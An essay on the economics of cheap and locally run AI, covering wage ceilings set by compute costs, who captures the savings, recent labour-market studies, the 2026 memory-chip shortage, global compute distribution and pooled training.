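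The compute-anchored wage should be a good guide to what people can charge when the AI's work can be checked quickly and reliably. The shopkeeper can place a test order to see whether her shopping cart works, but this won't reveal a security flaw that exposes her customers' card details. If checking for such flaws takes an expert, the expert's time adds to the cost of using AI, and the 12-cent ceiling no longer applies to the whole job.

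Li and colleagues argue that the cost of an AI system rises steeply with its accuracy. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost many times as much as building the good one, so companies often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The high cost protects workers less when a developer can spread it over millions of users. They estimate that firms sharing a system typically automate most of a task once they adopt it.

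The human part of a job often depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and never write down. A freelancer who has maintained a website for years may know that a supplier's system needs one odd piece of code. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that relied heavily on such knowledge or on communication with other people, and gave the models all the necessary background. When they gave less background, the models did worse. Their results therefore probably overstate how much of an ordinary job AI could take over.

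Liability is a different kind of barrier. Clients can demand that a freelancer correct a mistake, and sometimes sue. Open-weight models usually come without a warranty, so someone who runs one at home bears most of the consequences if it deletes a customer database. A business may reasonably pay a person, or a company selling a hosted service under contract, to take on that risk. Better models would make such accidents rarer, but law and insurance would still determine who pays for the rest.

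A gaming PC alone can't automate physical work such as fixing pipes or lifting patients. That work also needs robots, and some movements that people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, take a great deal of computing to control. Cheap language models reduce the cost of planning and paperwork in these jobs, but people still do most of the work.

Finally, some customers prefer to be served by a person. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were always available, knew them perfectly and matched the world's best therapists. He accepts that people enjoy art and sport partly because humans perform them, but expects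 this to provide growing wages for only a few. Others could keep jobs in hospitality or live entertainment, but if AI could do the same work to customers' satisfaction, the cost of the computing would still cap their pay.

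## Who gains when AI replaces or assists paid work

When AI makes a task cheaper, the saving can go to the worker as higher pay, to the employer as profit or to customers as lower prices. The AI supplier and chipmakers can also take a share. Who gets the saving depends mostly on who owns the model and how many competitors have one as good. The wage ceiling only limits what a worker can charge for a task that AI does equally well.

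### Dividing the saving

If the model always succeeded at the earlier $50 website repair, computing would cost 12 cents and 15 minutes of checking would cost $12.50. The total would be $12.62, a saving of $37.38.

If the freelancer owns the model and nobody else has one, he can keep charging $50 and finish in a quarter of the time, so he gets the whole saving. The shopkeeper saves $37.38 if she owns the model instead, because she pays only for the computing and the checking.

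If she rents the model, how the savings are split depends on her alternatives. A company with the only model that can do the job could charge her up to $37.50 before she went back to the freelancer. But if a free open-weight model does the job equally well, she won't pay much more than it costs to run that model. At the earlier estimate of 59 cents per repair for a hosted open model, the host receives less than 2% of what she saves on the freelancer's time, and she keeps the rest.

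Renting an open model therefore leaves the shopkeeper almost as well off as owning one. Her share of the gains depends most on whether a good open-weight model exists.

Hardware companies gain when chips are in short supply. A buyer who pays $6,000 for a graphics card with a list price of $2,000 pays an extra $4,000 to the companies that make and sell the card and its memory, which is as much as about 107 repairs would save.

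### Raffel's case for personal models

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argues that when a company replaces a worker with rented AI, the worker's pay goes to the AI provider. He worries that this would concentrate money and power in a few companies, and he recommends moving to local open-weight models.

His description is more likely to fit a closed frontier model than a model with a free equivalent, because a provider takes a large share only if no competitor offers a model that can do the same work. In the repair example, the freelancer loses $37.50 of work and the host collects 59 cents, so the shopkeeper keeps nearly all the money.

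A simple objection to his remedy is that an employer can download the same free model as the worker. Raffel concedes this, and sees no good reason to think that a company would keep a worker who has a local model if it could cheaply give the work to AI. He therefore proposes also building each person a model trained to reproduce their writing, tastes and preferences. An employer who wanted the model would have to hire the person, which would raise the worker's value.

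This would work only if nobody could steal or imitate the model, and only for jobs where customers will pay for a particular person's approach. Clients may want a particular illustrator's style, but the shopkeeper doesn't care whose preferences shaped the repair to her shopping cart. Many employers also have years of their staff's emails, code and reports, and could try to train a similar model on them.

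### Programmers produce more, but less of it reaches users

The best evidence on how AI affects output comes from programming. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends.

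Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

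The study measured output, not pay or profit, so it can't show how the company and its staff divided the gain. The extra output made more work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. They increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

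| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which makes the two strong complements. In a simple two-stage example with that elasticity and equal weights, doubling the amount of code raises final output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The people who do the remaining work should then be well placed to ask for more pay, unless AI can eventually do that work too.

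### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data show more directly what happens to workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised 2026) uses records for millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do or assist. In the August 2026 revision, which covers data up to June, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. The 19% is measured against the less exposed jobs, so it can differ from the actual fall in employment. For example, if both groups started at 100 and the less exposed jobs grew to 105, the exposed jobs would be at about 85, a fall of about 15%.

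The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the paper in August 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to assist their work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

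The main objection concerns timing. According to the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a research organisation, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. The group's *Looking for the Ladder* adds that job vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Few large businesses were using AI in production at that point. Fortune (2026) lists critics' other explanations, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and distortions from remote work.

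Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their August revision, the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and when they control for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends had begun to diverge before generative AI. They call the results early indicators, not proof of cause. A shock in 2022 alone doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening up to June 2026, so AI probably accounts for some of it, but the early part of the decline is weak evidence of an AI effect.

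The ADP sample also shows a larger effect than national surveys do, although *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that a later result from the US household survey is compatible with the ADP figure. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the same survey and finds that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one are included. Both findings could be true, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one and count as employed, but could well earn less.

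In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment was no different at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

There is less agreement about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted headcount rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report the opposite. Across 321 occupations, they find that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI. Slower wage growth alone doesn't establish this,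 because competition may have forced employers to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an asset manager, and their result needs confirmation from independent data.

Most of this evidence concerns hosted models. The developers in the company study used Cursor and Claude Code, and Demirer and colleagues tracked GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex. Some of these programs run on the developer's own computer, but their models run on a company's servers. The payroll studies classify occupations and don't record which software workers used. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how capable AI affects jobs, but they can't show whether workers do better when they own the model.

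### When dismissed workers stop spending

Even an employer who keeps the whole saving may not gain in the end, because dismissed workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers spend part of their wages on its products. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving but shares the lost sales with its competitors. Leaving out the cost of fitting AI into the business, the conditions are:

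one firm gains by automating if: saving per task > lost sales per task ÷ number of firms

all firms gain by automating together if: saving per task > lost sales per task

Suppose ten firms each pay a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $60, and each dismissed worker would have spent $60 of that $100 on the industry's products. A firm that automates alone saves $40 and loses only $6 of sales, because the $60 loss is split among the ten firms, so it gains $34. If all ten automate, each saves $40 but loses $60 of sales, which leaves it $20 worse off. Each firm still does better by automating, whatever the others do, so an agreement not to automate would collapse.

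Nearly free AI makes automation more attractive, but in this example the owners no longer lose money when every firm automates. If the AI costs nothing, each firm saves $100 and loses $60 per task, so the owners gain $40, while the workers still lose their wages. The owners lose money only when AI is moderately cheaper than people.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model AI that is free to run but expensive to fit into a business, assuming that each further task is harder to automate than the last. In their model, firms can still automate more than is good for their joint profit. This gets worse if AI produces more per task rather than just costing less, because each firm automates to take customers from the others and their efforts cancel out.

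The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Any such spending would replace some of the lost sales. In the example with free AI, the problem would disappear if owners spent 60% of their profits in the industry. If AI cost $60 per task, even spending all of their profits there would not be enough.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task. A universal basic income would support people's living standards, but in their model it doesn't change any firm's incentive to automate. They suggest tax authorities could measure automation from payroll and purchasing records. This would be harder with local models, since downloading a free model creates no purchase record.

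### Automation that becomes self-fulfilling

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm automates regardless of what other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) instead describes a local economy in which each firm's best choice depends on what its neighbours do. Firms such as law offices and design studios can keep a full team that works with AI, or replace part of it with rented AI. A full team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but it produces better work, so the firm can charge more and spends a smaller share of its sales on AI fees.

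Suppose a full team costs $200,000 a year and automation replaces three quarters of it. A firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees, and an automated firm keeps 60 cents. Workers spend half their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's sales | $800,000 | $725,000 |
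| Profit with a full team | $440,000 | $380,000 |
| Profit after automating | $430,000 | $385,000 |

A firm earns more by keeping its team if the other firms keep theirs. If the others automate, their former staff spend less, the local market shrinks, and the firm earns more by automating too. Either situation can therefore last. Each firm earns $440,000 when they all keep their teams and $385,000 when they all automate, but in an automated town no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone.

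Keeping profits in the local economy doesn't remove this trap and can make it more likely. With the figures above, if outsiders own the firms, both outcomes are possible when AI can replace about 73% to 80% of a team. If local people own all the firms and full-team sales are unchanged, the range widens to 69% to 80%. Local owners spend the payroll savings nearby, but automated firms send more of their sales revenue to the AI company, and that money leaves the region whoever owns the firm.

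Cheaper rented AI doesn't help firms either. Each firm competes with suppliers that have no specialised team and sell basic AI output. When the AI company cuts its price, those suppliers cut theirs and the firm has to follow, so AI fees take up the same share of the firm's sales as before.

The result could change if firms owned the AI model they use, but Banerjee and Wang consider only rented AI. Their equations imply that if local people owned the firms and all spending on running the model stayed in the region, total local spending would no longer depend on how many firms automated. With fixed wages, only one of the two outcomes would then be stable. Graphics cards usually come from elsewhere, so buying them still sends money out of the region. But a firm that pays mainly for electricity and an occasional card may send away much less than one that pays a closed provider for every task.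 This is the best argument in these economic models for owning AI rather than renting it, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Cheap AI in developing economies

In many countries, people who lose a regular job go into informal work, such as street trading, without legal protection or social insurance. About half of Latin American workers are informal, and in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras more than two thirds are. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models such an economy, in which formal firms import AI and informal workers don't use it.

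One study simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI. If AI replaces formal workers, firms need fewer of them and more people depend on informal work. If AI makes formal workers more productive, formal employment, wages and investment grow. A price near zero would presumably strengthen whichever effect dominates, but a simulation of a 1% change is a poor guide to how much.

The model treats all workers as one household, so it can't show which workers gain or lose. It also leaves out the possibility that informal workers could use AI themselves, which matters most for local AI. A street trader with a capable AI model on a phone could get help with accounts or letters to suppliers. This might raise informal incomes, but it wouldn't provide a pension or sick pay.

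### Scarce computing or scarce problems

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) explains who earns the income from AI by looking at what is scarce. In his model, businesses make money by solving problems, and AI can attempt each one with a known chance of success. If a solved problem is worth $100 and AI alone solves 80% of them, an attempt by AI is worth $80 on average.

- **There are more problems than computers can attempt.** The computing for one attempt rents for $80, and the right to work on a problem is worth nothing because there are plenty. People still earn a wage, since each problem they solve saves computing.
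- **There is more computing than problems, and AI can work alone.** Some computers stand idle, so the rent on computing falls to zero. Whoever owns the problem receives the $80. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and those who know more deal with its failures.
- **There is more computing than problems, but every problem needs a person.** Human time is now the scarce input, so all the income goes to workers. Pay becomes more equal, because the AI supplies most of the expertise.

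The shopkeeper owns a problem in this sense, since only she can decide who repairs her website. Larger companies own many more because they have the customers, the data and the legal permission to act. If local models made computing abundant and could work alone, the gains would go mainly to the people and companies that own problems. High prices for graphics cards suggest that computing is still scarce across the economy, which favours chip makers and data centres, but it may already be abundant for routine jobs that a gaming PC can do overnight.

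Garicano uses radiology as his example of AI that needs a person. By 2017, AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks, but demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Real cases vary too much for the software to work alone, and someone has to be liable for mistakes.

Computing may not stay abundant even if AI can work alone, because businesses can create new tasks for it. Creating a task costs money because someone must specify it, supply the data, check the result and make the result safe to pay for. If this costs $30 per task and an attempt is worth $80, businesses keep adding tasks until computing is scarce again and rents for $50. If creating a task costs $90, they add none, and the owners of existing tasks keep the income. Free weights do little to lower these costs, so cheaper checking and clearer liability rules would do more to protect wages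 in this model than a further fall in token prices.

### The one-person firm

In the most hopeful case, workers use cheap AI to start their own businesses. A freelancer with a good local model might do the work of a small agency without hiring anyone or paying an AI company, and would keep the profit.

This works well for the first freelancer to do it. If each repair takes him 15 minutes and he still charges $50, he earns almost $200 an hour. But his competitors can download the same model, and each can win customers by charging a little less. Prices keep falling until an hour's work pays about $50 again, which puts the price of a repair at $12.62. The freelancer then earns what he did before, and the shopkeepers who hire him pay less. The shopkeepers also compete, so they may pass some of the savings on to their own customers.

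The freelancers also need enough work. If each one does four repairs an hour instead of one, customers would have to order four times as many repairs to keep everyone busy. If customers order only twice as many, half the hours of paid work disappear.

Data on new apps suggest that demand may not keep up with supply. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play Store, Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of them attract almost no users. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The figures include companies of all sizes, so they don't directly test how one-person firms are doing, but they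 do show that finding customers hasn't become easier as quickly as making a product has.

A one-person firm can keep more of the gain if it has something competitors can't download, such as a trusted name, private data, long experience with a client's systems or, if Raffel's idea works, a personal model. Most of these advantages take years to build, which favours established freelancers over young people just starting out. Other workers would gain mainly as customers, through lower prices, which help people whose hourly pay and hours hold steady but do little for those who have lost most of their work.

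## Who can obtain hardware, and how much

A freelancer can't stay ahead for long by downloading a free model, because his competitors can download it too. But they may have very different amounts of compute, which determines how many copies of the model each of them can run, how fast and for how long.

### The same weights, different amounts of work

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is about 880,000 hours of agent work, which would take one home machine running one agent nonstop about 100 years.

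Agents write at different speeds, so tokens are a better comparison than hours. Epoch AI puts the speed of GPT-5.5, a large hosted model, at roughly 30 to 35 tokens per second. If OpenAI's agents each wrote 35 tokens per second the whole time, they produced about 111 billion tokens. The table shows how long other machines would take to produce that many.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Time for 111 billion tokens |
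|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on four linked Mac Studios | 14.7 | 239 years |
| Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090, one agent | 75 | 47 years |
| Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090, many requests at once | 1,452 | 2.4 years |
| Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 data-centre chips | 400,000 | 3.2 days |

These times are rough estimates, because real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, and long texts slow every machine down. The times also don't measure the quality of the output, and Muse Glimmer could easily write 111 billion tokens about fluid flow without finding a proof.

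The last row suggests that OpenAI needed only a small part of its hardware to run the 10,000 agents. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, one rack could generate text fast enough for all of them. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, they would need about 35 racks by Epoch AI's estimates, and more if OpenAI's model is larger than Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, but even one costs far more than a household could afford.

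People can also rent this much compute. Moonshot AI charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so 111 billion output tokens would cost about $444,000, plus input charges. Open weights let anyone try such a project, but only people with a lot of money can run it at this scale.

This hardly matters to the shopkeeper, because one machine can already do more routine repairs than she needs. The amount of compute matters most for work that benefits from thousands of attempts, such as mathematical research or searching software for security flaws.

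### The memory shortage of 2026

People buying more compute for home use in 2026 faced a severe shortage of memory chips. The main type is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which computers use as working memory. Graphics cards use a faster version, and AI accelerators use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimated worldwide DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments, measured in bits, grew by about 4% from the previous quarter, but the two growth figures cover different periods and can't be combined to calculate a yearly price rise. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that over the year, revenue from NAND, the chips used for storage, rose by around 400% and bit shipments rose by 14%, so the average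 price per bit was about 4.4 times its level a year earlier.

Memory makers can't expand output quickly, and they have favoured customers who run data centres. TrendForce reports in *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) that suppliers are prioritising servers over PCs and smartphones. In the second quarter, most of the added capacity went to servers, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). North American cloud companies then signed multi-year contracts and ordered extra server memory on top. TrendForce considers these extra orders the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

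Counterpoint expects servers to account for 56% of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026). It also expects total memory revenue to rise from 360 trillion won to 1,500 trillion. These figures imply that all other buyers will spend about 660 trillion won, up from 227 trillion. If the prices they pay have risen fourfold or more, they are spending nearly three times as much and getting less memory.

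AI agents have made the shortage worse, especially for PC buyers. A chatbot runs mostly on accelerators with HBM, but an agent also runs programs and handles files, which takes ordinary processors and memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Counterpoint's estimate that AI data centres have gone from four accelerators per ordinary processor to two, and may approach one (*全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each ordinary processor has 1.5 TB of memory, about as much as twelve of the most expensive MacBooks. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from conventional memory grew even faster.

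### How data centres make home AI more expensive

TechRadar puts the contract price of a common 2 GB DDR5 memory chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The table shows what the chips alone would cost at those prices for three sizes of computer.

| Memory | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | $70 | $384 |
| 32 GB | $139 | $768 |
| 128 GB | $557 | $3,072 |

*DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) reports a similar increase from the laptop maker Schenker. The 128 GB row matters most for local AI, because a laptop needs that much memory to run DeepSeek V4 Flash comfortably. Graphics cards are also scarce, and the RTX 5090 sells for about three times its list price.

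TrendForce finds that buyers are switching to smaller memory modules to save money. Having less memory is a minor nuisance for writing letters and browsing the web, but it limits which AI models a computer can run at all. Many new PCs may therefore be less suitable for local AI than the ones people would have bought at 2025 prices.

PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 62.7 million, down 20.1% from a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). This drop overstates the effect of the memory shortage, because sellers had stocked up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises. In June, IDC (2026) forecast a fall of 11.3% for the whole year, which is probably a better guide. IDC expects the average PC to cost 18.3% more in 2026 and doubts that prices will return to their 2025 level even when memory supply improves.

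Higher memory prices affect the cheapest phones more, because memory makes up more of their cost. Counterpoint puts the average price of DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents in earlier years. At that price, 4 GB of memory costs about $61, up from $6 to $10. A manufacturer can hardly make a profit on a $100 phone with that much memory, and IDC has warned that phones under $100 are becoming uneconomic to make.

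The shortage will probably last at least another year. IDC expects no meaningful relief before the end of 2027, and 凤凰网 reports that the main new factories won't start production until 2028. Gartner (2026) expects some new capacity in 2027 but thinks supply will stay tight. TrendForce forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise more slowly in the last quarter of 2026, by 10 to 15%, partly because PC and phone makers can't absorb much more and partly because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. Someone buying a single laptop has no such contract, and ICTbusiness describes how large brands use their size to secure memory ahead of smaller ones.

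OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that people's own PCs hold a large part of the scarce supply of memory, which he called "quite terrible", according to TechRadar. He later said people had taken this out of context. The economic case for his remark is reasonable, because memory in a data centre can serve hundreds of people at once, while memory in a home PC is idle most of the day. But moving memory to data centres would leave people more dependent on the companies that own them.

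Demand for hosted AI can therefore make local AI more expensive even as rising cloud prices make more people interested in running AI on their own devices, according to ICTbusiness.

### Why ordinary users may move to smaller models

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, that is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person each month. The shopkeeper's card could generate almost 200 million a month, but with a much smaller model.

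Epoch AI has no direct measure of demand. Its figure of tenfold growth a year comes from the number of tokens that companies process, both at Google and across all providers. With capacity growing only 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise each year by a factor of:

10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9

Epoch AI estimates that if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could supply 6 billion tokens per second for this kind of work. At the estimated growth rates, developers alone would use up that capacity in less than five months if their demand starts at the top of the range, or in just over three years if it starts at the bottom. Capacity may already be too small for agents that work with very long texts.

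Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and demand may have grown so fast partly because providers switched to smaller, cheaper models. But other evidence also points to a shortage. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at busy times, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

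When capacity runs short, large models become more expensive. A software company may pay the higher price because a better model saves its engineers hours of work. Someone who wants help with a letter probably won't, since a small model does that almost as well and needs far less compute per token. Epoch AI therefore expects everyday users to switch to smaller models, leaving the largest ones mainly for the most valuable uses.

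These users will not necessarily end up with worse AI than they have now. Small models are improving so quickly that Epoch AI expects them to match today's frontier models soon. Access to useful AI could keep spreading even as access to the best AI becomes more unequal.

### Who controls the chips

The companies that develop frontier models don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million. Anthropic probably used over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

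Google and Meta are harder to assess because they also use their chips for advertising, video recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier divisions used around half of the two companies' compute. It concludes that the five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's total.

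Not all of the rest is available to the public. Meta uses some of it to choose what people see on Instagram, and smaller AI companies own some. But a good part is for rent, including to companies that host open-weight models.

This spare capacity could shrink quickly. OpenAI has been increasing its compute about fourfold a year, while the world total has tripled. Epoch AI works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and keep growing at OpenAI's rate:

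share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share of compute would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration. Funding might run out before then, since spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. But even a smaller increase would leave less compute for companies that host open models, and would probably raise the prices those companies charge.

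### Differences between countries

Most countries have little AI compute of their own. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 large AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China had 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) found that only about 30 countries hosted public clouds that can run or train advanced AI.

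Hardware for home use is harder to afford in poor countries. The $7,600 machine from the earlier cost estimate costs about one month of average output per person in the United States, but more than seven years of it in Uganda, where output per person is roughly $1,000 a year. Imported graphics cards cost at least as much in Uganda as in rich countries, and in places with frequent power cuts the owner also needs a battery or generator.

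Small models narrow the gap somewhat. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 1.1 GB, which a modest phone can hold. The owner can use the model without an internet connection, which matters where mobile data is expensive or unreliable. But such a model is much weaker than Muse Glimmer, and high memory prices make it harder to sell cheap phones that can hold even a small model.

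For people with an internet connection, renting access to a hosted model is usually better than buying hardware. At the August 2025 price, one dollar bought about 2.2 million output tokens from a hosted Qwen3-32B. Renting works only if the user can pay online and the provider accepts customers from the user's country. Open weights help because a local company can host the same model and take local payments.

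People at a school, clinic or small business association could also share one machine. An RTX 5090 that generates 1,452 tokens per second in total could serve about 40 people at once at 35 tokens per second each. The $7,600 machine would then cost about $185 per person, or less if more people shared it and used it at different times. It could serve fewer people at once if they worked with long documents, and someone would have to maintain it. Even so, sharing seems a more realistic way to spread local AI in poor countries than waiting until everyone can afford a powerful laptop.

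Poor countries still have less compute than rich ones. A Ugandan programmer with a shared graphics card can do many of the same routine jobs as an American one, but can't run thousands of agents on a research problem.

### Running a model and making one

People who can run an open-weight model still depend on whoever trained it. Writing one token takes about two calculations per active parameter. Training takes about six per parameter for every token of training data, and developers use trillions of tokens:

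training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 30 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 calculations. An RTX 5090 that sustained 80 trillion calculations per second would need more than 1,000 years to do them.

The card also doesn't have enough memory to train the model. The usual training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores the weights at higher precision, along with the latest corrections and running averages of earlier ones. For 30 billion parameters that comes to 480 GB, compared with 16.8 GB for the shopkeeper's compressed copy.

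Adapting a finished model is much easier than training one from scratch. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which can be done on one graphics card for many smaller models. The developers in Uganda and Malaysia adapted Chinese models to local languages instead of training their own. But adaptation usually works best for skills the original model partly has, and it cannot replace the larger training runs that produce more capable models.

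### Pooling machines over the internet

Many small computers could in principle train a model together, but the main obstacle is communication between them. In a data centre, the chips share their corrections to the weights after every training step, often within seconds. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of corrections is about 20 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take almost 27 minutes to send it.

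Researchers have found ways to train a model across many machines while sending much less data between them. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for hundreds of steps before they combine their changes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents, but these were servers with eight H100s each, not gaming PCs.

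In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years.

Volunteers who pool their graphics cards seem unlikely to keep up with the leading AI companies, because early training runs of this kind were tiny and each further increase requires far more hardware. An RTX 5090 does the calculations used in training about a fifth as fast as an H100. Matching OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would take about 8 million of these cards, which would cost almost $50 billion at $6,000 each, and slow connections between them would waste some of their speed. Volunteers could plausibly train useful small or medium-sized models together.

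Pooling works much better for running models, because agents can work on separate attempts and exchange only short messages. Ten thousand owners of gaming PCs could each run one agent for 88 hours, the same number of agent-hours as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. At 500 watts per machine and $0.15 per kWh, the electricity would cost about $66,000, or $6.60 per owner. Their agents would be less capable than OpenAI's, and someone would have to divide up the work and check the results.

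Pools can also help with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the successful attempts. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which participants can do separately. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had trained.

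## What becomes scarce when AI labour is cheap

The argument's fourth premise is that once AI labour is cheap, more thinking adds little to output, because output is limited by inputs that thinking can't multiply, such as copper, farmland and power lines. Economists call an input that limits output a scarce factor. Pooling home computers adds computing power but doesn't add any of these other inputs.

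Suppose a town's factories make electric motors. Each motor takes two hours of AI labour, for design, planning and machine control, and 5 kg of copper. The factories can buy 275 kg of copper a day and can spend up to $1,000 a day on AI. If neither input can replace the other:

motors per day = the smaller of (AI hours ÷ 2) and (kg of copper ÷ 5)

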